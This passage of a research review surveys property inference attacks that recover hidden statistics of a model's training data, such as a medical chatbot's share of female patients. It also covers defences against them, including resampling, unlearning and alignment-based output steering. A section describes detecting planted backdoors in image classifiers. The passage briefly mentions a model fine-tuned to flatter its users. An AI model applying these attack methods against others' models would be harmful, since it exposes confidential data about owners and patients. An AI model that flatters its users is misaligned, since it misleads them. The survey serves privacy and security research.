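Training adjusts the probes p as well as the classifier. *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues, 2024) compared this method directly with weight statistics and with a graph-based network. The table shows two of the paper's four tests. One is to name the type of clothing in a picture stored by a target network, which returns the picture's brightness at any position. The other is to rank image classifiers by accuracy.

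| Method | Type of clothing (accuracy) | Ranking by accuracy (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics | 41.8% | 0.719 |
| Graph network | 72.7% | 0.817 |
| Graph network with 128 probes | 74.5% | 0.885 |
| 128 probes, adjusted directly | 80.8% | 0.889 |
| 128 probes from a generator | 87.7% | 0.932 |

The clothing test favours probes because each query returns one point of the stored picture. Simple probes also did better than a graph network without probes on the ranking test, which is a fairer comparison.

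Learning the probes directly gave little benefit. On the clothing test, 128 random positions gave 85.6% accuracy, more than the 80.8% from learned ones. Kahana and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Their improved method creates all the probes with one generator, a stack of linear layers that can produce only fairly regular patterns. The method used about 28 times less computation than the graph network in one test and more than a thousand times less in another.

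Kahana and colleagues also found that accurate networks gave sharp probabilities in response to the probes, while inaccurate ones spread theirs more evenly. A classifier that received only a measure of this spread for each probe still reached a τ of 0.877, so the original classifier predicts a network's accuracy largely from how confident the network is on strange inputs.

The trained probes need only black-box access to the target. They require the inputs and outputs to mean the same thing in every model, so they fail on a collection of classifiers with different sets of classes. Training them also requires running every model in the collection repeatedly, which takes a lot of compute if the models are large.

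### Public models with a common ancestor

Researchers have since applied probes to a single layer inside the network, so the other layers don't have to run and the network's outputs can have any meaning. *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026) describes the basic step as S = XU, where X is the layer's weight matrix and each column of U is a probe.

Reading a model's properties from its weights works best within a model tree, a group of models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model. Most owners who use an open-weight release fine-tune it. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so the neurons should mostly keep their roles and order, which makes the weights easier to compare across models.

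Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) improved the method in *The Reference Matters* by subtracting the common ancestor's weights before applying the probes. If a weight is 0.800 in the ancestor, 0.803 in one descendant and 0.798 in another, the probe receives 0.003 and −0.002, without the much larger shared value. A refined version learns what to subtract, starting from the average of the descendants' weights, so it doesn't need a copy of the ancestor.

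They tested this on Model Jungle, a collection of fine-tuned models built for such research. The task was to determine which image classes each model was trained on. The columns show model trees descended from four different pre-trained image models.

| Method | ResNet | SupViT | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics | 65.8% | 52.4% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| Best earlier probing method | 91.1% | 92.4% | 81.2% | 77.9% |
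| Ancestor subtracted | 96.8% | 95.9% | 83.8% | 77.9% |
| Learned reference subtracted | 97.3% | 96.5% | 85.2% | 79.1% |

Weight statistics had predicted the accuracy of small networks well, but they failed almost completely on three of the four trees. Subtracting a known ancestor adds no information about the descendants, so the gains in the third row come from making existing information easier to learn.

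Some owners publish only the change that fine-tuning made. In LoRA, a common method, the original weight matrix W stays fixed and training produces a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. If W is 1,000 by 1,000 and B has eight columns, B and A together contain 16,000 numbers, compared with a million in W. Because BA is the change itself, the attacker does not need to subtract the original weights.

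Shin and colleagues trained a probe on LoRA updates for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to predict which class of images each update was trained on. On the larger of two collections, the probe was right 99.0% of the time for classes seen in its training and 98.5% for new classes. The best earlier method scored 98.0% and 97.1%. The scores on new classes may overstate how well the methods generalize, because that test seems easier. An older probing method scored 32.2% on seen classes and 52.8% on new ones.

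All these results come from probes trained on other members of the same tree. Shin and colleagues can share one part of their system between trees, but they still need a reference for each tree. This restriction is mild for an attacker who knows which public model the target descends from and can fine-tune shadow models from it, but it would be serious if the owner had trained the target from scratch.

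### Larger networks and hidden backdoors

Methods that read all the weights have been difficult to scale to large networks. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026) reports that nearly all earlier ones handled networks with at most tens of thousands of parameters. In the exception it cites, researchers trained a graph network on models of up to 1.6 million parameters and applied it to a language model with 111 million. They had to use a random 5% of the connections, and each prediction took more than ten seconds.

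Kalogeropoulos and colleagues process the individual neurons only briefly, then merge each layer or block into a single node. Merging turns the 262,144 connections between two neighbouring layers of 512 neurons into one edge. It combines neurons in a way that ignores their order, which preserves the symmetry. On collections of image models with up to 86 million parameters, this method matched or improved on ordinary graph networks while using fewer computing resources. The gains were largest when training examples were scarce and on the larger collections of vision transformers.

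One of the new collections consists of image classifiers with planted backdoors, which the method has to detect. A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when the input contains a certain trigger, such as a small sticker in the corner of a photograph. Whoever supplies the training data can plant one by adding the sticker to some pictures and labelling them falsely. The model still works normally on other pictures, so someone who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to discover the backdoor by measuring accuracy. Since the rule must be somewhere in the weights, it makes sense to look for it there.

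A detector of this kind learns from backdoors that researchers planted. A real attacker can use a different type of trigger or train it into the network differently, and may know how the detector works. Accuracy predictors performed much worse on unfamiliar networks, even though nobody had designed those networks to mislead them.

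## Property inference against generative and language models

Most target models so far have been classifiers. To learn the share of women in a smile detector's training data, an attacker has to infer it from indirect signs in the detector's answers or weights. An image generator produces faces, so the attacker can estimate the share by counting the women among them. If 30% of the training portraits were of women and the generator imitates its training data well, about 30% of its faces will be women's.

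### Counting the property in samples

The attacker draws n samples from the model, s₁ to sₙ, and applies a labelling function P̂ that returns 1 for a sample with the property and 0 for one without. The estimated property ratio is

r̂ = (1/n) Σ P̂(sᵢ).

An attacker can estimate how common a property is in a generator's training data by sampling its outputs and measuring the share that have the property. This takes only black-box access and requires neither shadow models nor a pair of hypotheses to choose between. If half of a generator's faces are women's, the standard error of the estimated share with 2,000 samples is √(0.25 / 2,000), or about 1.1 percentage points. The larger risk is that the generator produces women's faces more or less often than they appear in its training data, which drawing more samples does not correct.

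Zhou, Chen, Shen and Zhang introduced property inference attacks on generative adversarial networks (GANs) in 2021, according to *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* by Huang, Yadav and colleagues. In a GAN, a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The attack estimated what share of the training portraits showed people of a given sex or race.

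Diffusion models are trained by adding noise to real examples step by step and teaching a neural network to reverse the process, so it can turn pure noise into a new example. In *Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) extend the idea of an earlier counting attack on image diffusion models to models that generate graphs, such as molecules or social networks. They sampled 1,000 graphs from each target model and computed the average number of links per node and the average density, the share of possible links that exist.

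On one collection of social networks, the true average was 5.27 links per node, and the best estimate missed it by 0.005. Across six collections and three types of diffusion model, the error was between 0.1% and 13% of the true value for links and between 1% and 37% for density. (Wang and colleagues give maximums of 7.5% and 18.8%, which several of their own results exceed.)

These errors depend as much on the generator as on the attack. A graph generator is supposed to reproduce the typical density of its training graphs, so an owner who offers samples can hardly keep their average density secret. The share of women among a medical chatbot's training patients could more reasonably be kept secret, because the chatbot is meant to answer questions rather than to reproduce the makeup of its training data.

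### A chatbot that learned from patients

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Organisations often fine-tune a general model on their own records. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three open-weight base models, Llama 1, Llama 3 and Pythia, on ChatDoctor, a collection of patients' questions and doctors' replies.

To test whether an attacker could infer the patients' sex ratio, the researchers built training sets of 6,500 conversations in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were women, with three sets for each ratio. The language model GPT-4o labelled each patient's sex from explicit statements or from hints such as a pregnancy, and the researchers dropped unclear cases. A manual check of 100 labels found no errors.

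They fine-tuned the models in two ways. Let I be a fixed instruction, x the patient's text and y the doctor's reply. Training on answers only minimises

−Σ log f(yᵢ | I, x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁),

where f is the probability that the model gives to the next token. The sum covers only the doctor's tokens. Training on whole conversations minimises

−Σ log f(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁),

where the tokens t run through the instruction, the question and the reply. A model trained this way also learns to write the patient's part.

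A language model needs a prompt before it generates anything, so the attacker has to steer it towards text like the training data. The researchers asked each model to continue openings such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question." They used three prompts, generated 2,000 texts from each, and had GPT-4o label the sex of the patient. For a prompt t, the estimate r̂ₜ is the share of women among the texts S*ₜ that reveal the patient's sex, and the final estimate averages over the set of prompts T:

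r̂ₜ = (1/|S*ₜ|) Σ P̂(s), r̂ = (1/|T|) Σ r̂ₜ.

If 1,200 of the 2,000 texts reveal the patient's sex and 600 of those patients are women, r̂ₜ is 0.5.

### Counting words

The other attack by Huang and colleagues brings back shadow models. It rests on the idea that certain words appear more often in a model's texts when its training data had more women:

1. Fine-tune shadow models on other ChatDoctor conversations, with women making up 20% to 80% of the patients in steps of 10 points. The researchers used five or six models per ratio.
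2. Generate about 100,000 texts per prompt from each shadow model, and record for every word the share of texts that contain it.
3. Keep the words whose shares best predict the ratio.
4. Train a regression model, built from decision trees, to predict the ratio from those shares.
5. Count the same words in the target's texts and apply the regression.

The meta-classifier here takes word counts as input, not the model's weights. The attacker must still know the base model, the fine-tuning procedure and the training set size, and must have similar data that differs only in its property ratio.

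For Llama 1 trained on whole conversations, the attacker chose obvious words. The frequency of "female" correlated with the share of women at 0.96, and that of "his" at −0.96. After training on answers only, the correlations were weaker, and the words chosen for Llama 3 included "cigarette", "squats" and "particular". Some of these words may reflect differences between men's and women's complaints. Others were probably chosen by chance, because the attacker picks from a large vocabulary and has only about 40 shadow models to check against.

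### Whole conversations and answers alone

The table gives the average error in the estimated share of women, in percentage points. An attacker who always guessed 50% would have an average error of 13.3 points over the three ratios.

| Base model | Answers only, counting patients | Answers only, counting words | Whole conversations, counting patients | Whole conversations, counting words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
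| Llama 1 | 17.8 | 8.5 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Pythia | 26.8 | 13.1 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3 | 14.5 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 3.9 |

Both attacks work well on models trained on whole conversations, and the simpler one works slightly better. On models trained on answers only, counting patients is worse than guessing. Counting words helps against the two Llama models but not against Pythia.

The loss functions explain most of this. When a model is trained on answers, its loss depends only on how well it predicts the doctor's words given the patient's. The right reply to a particular question about chest pain is the same whether 30% or 70% of the other patients were women. Hartmann and colleagues described this case, in which the property is part of the model's input.

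When the attacker prompts such a model to write as a patient, the output largely reflects the base model. Before it was fine-tuned on ChatDoctor, Llama 1 wrote 64% of its patients as women. After it was trained on answers, the attack's estimates of the share of women were off by 36.5 points when the true share was 30%, by 15.5 points at 50%, and by 1.5 points at 70%. A model that wrote about two-thirds of its patients as women regardless of its training data would produce this pattern, in which case the small error at 70% would be a coincidence.

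*Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, a follow-up by the same researchers, tests a defence and reports similar results for undefended models. With Llama 1 as the base model, counting patients gave an error of 0.035 after training on whole conversations and 0.18 after training on answers, against 0.13 for guessing. Counting words gave errors of 0.033 and 0.10 in the same two cases.

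The follow-up also includes a less favourable test, with Qwen 2.5 as the base model and medical calculations as the data. The property was the share of records that use a certain formula for kidney function (3%, 5% or 7%). After training on whole records, counting texts was off by 1.0 percentage points and counting words by 0.9, barely better than always guessing 5%, which was off by 1.3. After training on answers, the counting attack was off by 21 percentage points. The strong results on ChatDoctor may therefore depend on a property that varies widely and that nearly every conversation in the training set reveals.

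Huang and colleagues also tried two methods that need less computation to estimate the share of female patients in the training data. Asking the Llama models for the percentage gave errors of 13 to 16 percentage points, about as bad as guessing, and Pythia produced no answer. They also adapted the threshold test of Suri and Evans by measuring how well each model predicts texts from female and from male patients. In five of six settings, this was worse than always answering "50%".

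Knowing the target's base model matters mainly when the target was trained on answers. When the researchers trained shadow models from Llama 3 to attack a Llama 1 target, the word-count error at true shares of 30% and 70% rose from about 7 percentage points to 20, the same error as always guessing 50%. The change made little difference for models trained on whole conversations.

### Diagnoses

Huang and colleagues expected diagnoses to leak even after training on answers, because a diagnosis shows in the doctor's reply as well as the patient's question, whereas a patient's sex mostly shows in the question. They fine-tuned models on 50,000 conversations, of which 5.1% concerned mental disorders, 12.7% digestive disorders and 10.6% childbirth, and applied only the counting attack. The table gives the errors for Llama 3 in percentage points, including the base model's errors before fine-tuning.

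| Property | Before fine-tuning | Answers only | Whole conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental disorders | 3.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Digestive disorders | 4.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Childbirth | 10.3 | 7.7 | 4.6 |

Training on answers moved Llama 3 closer to the true shares. Fine-tuning Pythia did not reduce its error for mental disorders, which was 1.8 points before and 1.8 or 1.9 after. Childbirth was the hardest topic for every model. Only 0.3% of the base Llama 3's texts were about it, and the researchers suspect that safety training had suppressed the topic.

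This experiment is weaker evidence than the one on sex because each diagnosis had only one true share, so a fixed answer that happened to be close to it would look like a successful attack. For example, when asked directly for the share of digestive disorders, Llama 1 was off by less than 0.2 points, but it gave the same figure every time and was off by 9.2 points on the childbirth share.

### No demonstrated attack on the weights

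The follow-up describes these two attacks as the only ones shown to work on language models. By that account, nobody has yet shown that an attacker can read a property ratio from a large language model's weights. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Huang and colleagues as inferring information from weights, but both attacks in that work use only generated text.

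One obstacle is the time needed to train shadow models. Huang and colleagues took 1.5 to 3 hours on two GPUs to fine-tune one model on 6,500 conversations. At that rate, training the 1,600 shadow models used in the original set-based attack would take 100 to 200 days on the same hardware. An attacker might need fewer shadow models if they read only the LoRA update, as Shin and colleagues did for image generators. This could be tested on the models Huang and colleagues attacked, which were also LoRA fine-tunes.

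### What else the parameters reveal

In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) used a fine-tuned model's parameters to infer the size of its training set, which the word-count attacker has to know. They tested fine-tuned versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, not language models.

"Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights" reports that smaller training sets leave larger LoRA updates, which it attributes to faster overfitting. Its attack computes the singular values of each layer's update, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. It then matches each layer to the most similar layer among the attacker's own models and predicts the training set size that the most layers match. For sets of one to six images, the average error was 0.36 images, and the prediction was exact 69% of the time, compared with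 17% for guessing. With larger sets, the accuracy was 86% to 92%, but the attack had to choose among only five or six widely spaced sizes, such as 1, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000.

Morris and colleagues looked for substitute data instead of a single number. They assume that the attacker has both the base model's weights θ₀ and the fine-tuned weights θ₁, as with many open-weight releases. Let g(x) be the change that one training step on text x would make to the base weights. The method searches public text for a set B that maximises

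Σ g(x) · (θ₁ − θ₀), summed over the texts x in B.

Suppose a model had only two weights and fine-tuning changed them by 0.3 and −0.1. A text whose training step is (0.02, −0.01) scores 0.006 + 0.001 = 0.007, and one whose step is (−0.01, 0.03) scores −0.006, so the attacker prefers the first. The method adds texts one at a time, taking into account those already chosen. Picking the texts with the highest individual scores gives many near-duplicates, and in one test it did worse than picking at random.

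In that test, the target was a version of the language model GPT-2 that sorted news articles into four topics. The attacker chose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, labeled them with the target, and trained a new classifier on the result. The classifier reached 80% accuracy, compared with 66% when trained on randomly chosen passages and 88% when trained on the real training data. For a version of Llama 3.2 fine-tuned on web documents, the method lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 3.3 to 2.3. Training on the real data gave 2.0.

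The method finds texts that affect training in a similar way to the original texts, but they need not resemble the originals. In the Llama test, the chosen texts were hardly closer to the real ones in meaning or vocabulary than random texts were. An attacker could measure the share of chosen texts that have a property, but Morris and colleagues didn't test whether that share would match the share in the training data.

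A model's activations can reveal the topic it was fine-tuned on. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran a base model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They averaged the difference between the two models' activations in a middle layer, separately for each of the first five tokens. They translated these averages into words the model associates with them, and also added them to the fine-tuned model's activations while it was writing. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. With the difference added, it gave a cake recipe when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

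GPT-5 used these clues to try to work out what each of 33 models had learned, and it identified the general topic or purpose for 91% of them. Without the clues, it did so for 39%, even though it could send each model 50 prompts instead of five.

The signal comes from what all the fine-tuning examples have in common. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, GPT-5 no longer did well on any model, and the broad training that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no trace. A model trained on ChatDoctor would therefore probably reveal that its data was medical, which an attacker would already know. The share of women in the data is harder to infer, because it is not a theme of every conversation.

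Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made many fine-tuned models with known changes and used them to train an adapter, a small add-on to a network. With the adapter attached, a new fine-tuned model describes in words how it has changed. Like Ateniese and colleagues, they used labelled models as training examples, but their method produces a description instead of a guess between two properties. *Imprint Reader* (2026) has the same aim for factual and behavioural changes.

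*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) tested whether a language model could tell from other language models' weights what they were trained on. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was given the middle layers of three small language models, about 7 million weights each. One model was trained on Python code, one on English, and one on Japanese written in Latin letters. Claude could compute anything from the weights but could not run the models. It answered "English" in all 15 attempts, so it was right only for the English model.

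The study Kundu tried to replicate had reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered correctly six times out of six. The two experiments used different networks, so the gap may not be due only to which model read the weights. Claude did find the parts of each network that copy earlier text in all 15 attempts. In all six attempts, it also identified which of two fine-tuned models had learned to flatter its users, a task GPT-6 Astra had failed from weights alone. Kundu concludes that Claude recognises familiar structures in the weights but relies on its expectations when asked what data a network learned from.

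## What reduces the leakage

Differential privacy, the usual protection for training data, hides individual records, but Suri and Evans argue that it does nothing to hide the proportion of records with a given property. Researchers have since tried several other defences, two of which lost most of their effect when the attacker copied them.

### What differential privacy promises

A training procedure M is differentially private with a budget of ε if, for any two data sets D1 and D2 that differ in one record, and for any possible result t,

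Pr[M(D1) = t] / Pr[M(D2) = t] ≤ e^ε.

Under differential privacy with ε = 1, including one person's record changes the probability that training produces any particular model by a factor of at most 2.72. The finished model is therefore only weak evidence about whether that person was in the data.

Changing a ratio means changing many people's records. To turn 10,000 census records from 38% women into 65% women, the owner has to replace 2,700 men with women. At ε = 1, differential privacy allows the probability of an output to change by at least a factor of e for each replacement, or e^2,700 in all. An attacker may still be unable to tell the two data sets apart, but differential privacy doesn't usefully guarantee it.

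*QuanText* gives a more intuitive reason. The noise that hides individuals pushes values up as often as down, so it largely cancels out in an average. Suppose 1,000 records each hold a 1 for a woman or a 0 for a man, and the owner adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each. A single entry then reveals little about the person, but the average, which estimates the share of women, is typically off by about 3 percentage points (1/√1,000).

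Group differential privacy extends the bound to a change of many records. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) compared it with Chen and Ohrimenko's own mechanisms, which formally guarantee privacy for properties of a distribution. The attacker had to decide whether 45% or 55% of the records behind published statistics had a certain property, and group differential privacy gave the strongest protection. But each data set had only 100 records, so the two cases differed by ten records. Hiding a difference of thousands would take far more noise. Suri and colleagues add that Chen and Ohrimenko's own mechanisms protect statistics and do not apply to trained models.

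### Training with noise

Ateniese and colleagues argued in 2013 that adding noise does not stop the leakage, whether the owner adds it before, during or after training. If the owner alters the data before training, the model reveals properties of the altered data, and those are the properties that made the product good and that a rival wants to know. Noise added during training has to stay small enough for the model to work. If the owner adds noise to the model's output, an attacker who has the software can disable that step.

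They tested the last case on a traffic classifier that groups similar connections into clusters and stores the centre of each. They trained an ordinary version and a differentially private one on 70 data sets, some with Google traffic and some without. In plots of the centres, data sets with Google traffic were easy to tell from those without it in both versions. This is weak evidence, because they judged the plots by eye and the presence of Google traffic is easy to detect. Suri and colleagues also point out that the attacker's data partly overlapped with the owner's.

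Suri and colleagues ran a stricter test without overlap. They trained income classifiers on census data with a method that limits each record's influence on every weight update and adds noise to the result. A smaller ε means more noise. They then used the KL divergence attack, which compares the target model's predictions with those of shadow models, to infer the share of women in the training data.

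| Training of the target | Accuracy at predicting income | Attack with ordinary shadow models | Attack with equally noisy shadow models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 77.9% | 82.5% | – |
| ε = 1.0 | 77.0% | 69.3% | 86.4% |
| ε = 0.12 | 75.6% | 73.4% | 91.5% |

The noise added in differentially private training seems to help when the attacker trains shadow models without it, mainly because it makes the target model unlike them. If the attacker trains the shadow models with the same noise, the attack works better than it does without any defence. Attackers can realistically do this, because organisations that release differentially private models often publish their ε.

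The stricter budget (ε = 0.12) leaked more than the looser one (ε = 1.0) in both attack columns, although the caption of Suri and colleagues' chart states the opposite. They don't explain this. Simpler models had leaked more than neural networks on the same data, so perhaps the noise increased leakage by keeping the networks from learning anything complicated. The evidence against ε = 1.0 as a defence is also less clear than the accuracy suggests, because the average n_leaked against the informed attacker was 2.9 records, compared with 4.2 without a defence and 4.8 at ε = 0.12.

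### Noise in labels and pictures

Ganju and colleagues suggested flipping some of the training labels at random, so that the weights would differ from those of the attacker's shadow models. Suri and colleagues found that this gives little protection for the accuracy it sacrifices. With 20% of the labels flipped, the attack's success rate on the income classifiers fell from 82.5% to 78.9%, and the classifiers lost 0.6 points of accuracy. With 40% flipped, the attack's success rate fell to 70.0% and the classifiers lost 3 points. The attack on X-ray sex classifiers still succeeded 95.7% of the time with 20% flipped. On the portraits, flipping 40% left the smile detectors hardly better than guessing.

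At each training step, adversarial training slightly alters every picture in the way that most misleads the model, then trains the model on the altered version. Suri and colleagues reasoned that such a model would ignore irrelevant details, including traces of the property. The opposite happened with the smile detectors, except when the defence ruined the model.

| Largest change to a pixel (of 255) | Accuracy at detecting smiles | Attack on the share of women |
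|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| 4 | 90.4% | 86.8% |
| 8 | 88.5% | 88.3% |
| 16 | 75.7% | 58.9% |

Their explanation is that adversarial training makes a model rely more on signals that truly relate to its task, and sex is related to smiling in these portraits.

Stock and colleagues tried simpler ways of preparing the data. Adding random noise to every picture reduced the accuracy of an attack on face classifiers from 86.5% to 52%, but the classifiers lost 13 points of accuracy. Scattering black and white pixels over the pictures reduced the attack's accuracy to 53%, and the classifiers lost 4.4 points. On census data, they tried removing the sex column, blurring the records until each matched several others, and training on artificial records modelled on the real ones. An attack that infers the share of women was 91.5% accurate without these methods and 61% to 64% accurate with any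 one of them, while the models lost 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. They did not test an attacker who prepares the shadow models' data in the same way, which they expect would weaken the protection.

### Changing the weights after training

Ganju and colleagues propose randomly rescaling the neurons of a ReLU network. This does not reduce accuracy, because it leaves the network's function unchanged. For the same reason, it does not protect against black-box attacks, as Suri and Evans point out. It also gives little protection against white-box attacks. Hartmann and colleagues note that the attacker can randomly rescale the shadow models in the same way, and Suri and colleagues note that the meta-classifier can be designed to ignore scale.

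Property unlearning, the method that Stock and colleagues devised, changes what the network computes, but only slightly. The owner first mounts the attack on their own model by training shadow models and a set-based meta-classifier. Suppose this meta-classifier gives a 92.3% probability that the training set has property A and 7.7% that it has property B. The owner then adjusts the target model:

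1. Calculate how each of the target's weights should change to bring the two probabilities closer to 50% each.
2. Change the weights a little in that direction.
3. Run the meta-classifier again. If it is now less certain, keep the change. Otherwise undo it and try a step half as large.
4. Stop when the meta-classifier can no longer favour either answer.

This usually took 2 to 20 rounds and less than half a minute, but preparing the meta-classifier took much longer. Stock and colleagues trained 4,000 shadow models for each data set, which would take about two weeks at their speed of five minutes per face classifier.

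The defence worked on all three data sets against the meta-classifier used for the unlearning. The meta-classifiers were right at least 99% of the time before unlearning, and their outputs centred on 50% afterwards. The target models lost between 0.2 and 0.8 points of accuracy on average. But every model with a given property had trained on the same list of records, so the meta-classifiers may have detected the lists rather than the proportions. The strict census tests make this likely, since a meta-classifier there had trouble distinguishing 38% women from 65%, whereas one here distinguished 33% from 50% almost every time.

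An outside attacker would train a different meta-classifier from the one used for unlearning. To simulate this, Stock and colleagues trained 20 meta-classifiers for networks that read handwritten digits, where the property was whether the training images contained noise. They applied unlearning to 200 target models against 15 of the meta-classifiers in turn, tested the models with the other five, and then rotated the roles. After one round of unlearning, a meta-classifier that hadn't been used for unlearning still identified the right property for most of the models. After about ten rounds, the average output of the test meta-classifiers was close to 50%.

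The average is misleading because some test meta-classifiers were still confidently right about almost all 200 models after 15 rounds, while others had become confidently wrong because the unlearning had pushed the weights too far. These wrong answers don't protect against an attacker who knows about the defence. The attacker could apply unlearning to spare shadow models, find that the meta-classifier is now consistently wrong, and reverse its answers.

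Two further experiments suggest why the protection doesn't transfer. The first used LIME, which varies a classifier's inputs to find out which ones affect its answer, on two meta-classifiers trained on the same shadow models. They relied on clearly different weights of the same target. The second applied t-SNE, which places similar items close together on a plane without knowing their labels, to the weights alone. The digit networks separated by property well enough that a model's distance from the centre of the plot identified its property correctly 86.7% of the time. For face classifiers trained on only white people or on none, the figure was 72.0%. The census models did not separate.

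Stock and colleagues conjecture from this that a property leaves traces throughout the weights, so no adjustment after training can remove them all without harming the model. The evidence for images is good, but both image properties were extreme, and the census result doesn't settle whether a modest change in a ratio also leaves traces throughout the weights.

### Choosing the ratio before training

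An owner can also change the ratio itself. If 70% of 10,000 records are women's and the owner wants to hide that, undersampling discards women's records at random until 3,000 remain, matching the 3,000 men's records. Oversampling keeps every record and repeats some of the men's until the numbers match. Either way, the model trains on balanced data instead of data that is 70% women's records.

Suri and colleagues tested this on three kinds of model. The attacker had to distinguish originally balanced data from data that the owner had rebalanced.

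| Task and hidden property | No defence | Undersampling | Oversampling | Undersampling, attacker copies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, share of women | 82.5% | 56.7% | 51.9% | 80.4% |
| Smile, share of women | 85.3% | 53.7% | 53.8% | 64.7% |
| Sex from X-rays, share of younger patients | 99.8% | 59.1% | 60.2% | 50.0% |

Resampling lowered the models' accuracy by at most 1.2 points, which gives it by far the best trade-off between leakage and accuracy among the defences for classifiers. Suri and colleagues call it the only reliably effective one.

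The last column weakens that conclusion. There, the attacker rebalanced the shadow models' data as the owner had, which restored nearly all of the attack's accuracy on the census data. The attack probably works by detecting the size of the training set. In the example, the rebalanced set has 6,000 records, while a set that was balanced from the start would still have 10,000. An attacker who detects the difference learns that the original was not balanced, though not necessarily which way it was skewed. An owner could prevent this by cutting every training set to the same size, but would have to discard more data.

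Resampling also requires the owner to know which property an attacker will want. Hiding one attribute discards little data, but hiding three yes-or-no attributes and their combinations requires balancing eight groups. If the smallest group holds 2% of the records, undersampling the others to match it keeps only 16% of the data.

Balancing the training data by one attribute has varying effects on groups defined by other attributes. Suri and colleagues balanced the census data by sex and checked the income classifiers by race. When they balanced it by discarding men's records, precision (the share of "high income" predictions that are correct) fell by 2% for non-white people and stayed about the same for white people. On the portraits, the effects were negligible. On the X-rays, precision rose for some groups and fell for others, by as much as 20%.

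*QuanText* applies a similar idea to text that an owner wants to publish, and also accounts for other attributes that can reveal the secret. If someone changed the patients in a collection of medical conversations from women to men but left their complaints alone, an attacker could still infer something about the original share of women from the number of pregnancies. The method therefore changes the secret and the attributes linked to it together. It prepares several candidate mixes of attributes, picks one at random from those closest to the real mix, and has a language model rewrite each text to fit. Under ideal conditions, this limits how much the released text, or a model trained on it, can improve any attacker's guess. The rewritten text is less authentic, since a review that praised a restaurant may become a complaint.

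### Making a model treat groups alike

*Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* proposes to hide a group's share by making the model equally accurate for every group. After ordinary training, the owner fine-tunes the model on data from the other candidate distribution, with a penalty for unequal error rates, and mixes in some of the original data so the model does not forget it. The paper derives a bound on the attacker's advantage:

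Adv ≤ Δ · W.

Δ is the largest difference between two groups in the rate at which the model predicts "yes" for people with the same true label. W measures how much the groups' shares, among people with the same label, differ between the candidate distributions. If an income classifier correctly identifies 70% of high-earning men and 60% of high-earning women, and the gap is smaller for low earners, Δ is 0.10. If a group's share is 38% in one candidate distribution and 65% in the other, W is about 0.27, so the attacker's advantage is at most about 0.10 × 0.27 = 0.027.

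The bound cannot hold for every attacker. Since Δ is never more than 1, the bound implies that no attack should have an advantage much above 0.3 when distinguishing between sources with 20% and 50% women. But the KL divergence attack distinguished such models on census data with 89.8% accuracy, an advantage of 0.80. The bound fails because its proof equates the attacker's advantage with the difference in how often the model answers "yes" on the two distributions, while an attacker can also compare probabilities record by record or read the weights.

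The experimental results are more modest than the theorem. On one income data set, the accuracy gap that the attacker exploits fell from about 15% to under 4%, and in most runs on six data sets it ended below 10%. All the attackers had black-box access.

### Steering a language model's output

Resampling is awkward for a language model that the owner has already fine-tuned, because it means training again. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, from June 2026, instead changes the fine-tuned model so that the texts it writes show a ratio the owner chooses. It does this with two methods that developers normally use to make chatbots helpful and polite.

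Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which is marked as better. It makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, with a fixed copy of the original model as the reference.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write a group of answers and gives each one a score. It then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely, and repeats the process with the updated model.

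To hide the share of women among a medical chatbot's training patients, the owner chooses a target share of 50%. If the model writes 30% of its patients as women, DPO treats texts about women as the better answers, and GRPO gives them a score of 1 and texts about men a score of 0. If the share is above the target, texts about men are preferred instead. GRPO training stops once the share is within three points of the target.

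The researchers tested this on Llama 1 models fine-tuned on whole conversations from ChatDoctor, with true shares of 30%, 50% and 70%. The table gives the average error of the two known attacks in percentage points, so a higher number means better protection. Always guessing 50% gives an error of about 13 points. The last column shows how closely the model's replies match a doctor's.

| Defence | Counting patients | Counting words | Quality of replies |
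|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.841 |
| Undersampling | 13.9 | 13.4 | 0.845 |
| More random choice of words | 9.2 | 28.9 | 0.802 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 6.9 | 0.842 |
| GRPO | 13.6 | 8.2 | 0.841 |

DPO and GRPO stopped the attack that counts patients, but the attack that counts words was still about twice as accurate as guessing. This is probably because the training changes how often the model writes about women, but not every word correlated with their original share. Undersampling stopped both attacks. The DPO error of 17.4 may also overstate the protection. If it means that models starting at 30% ended up slightly above 50%, an attacker who knew about the defence could infer the original share from the overshoot.

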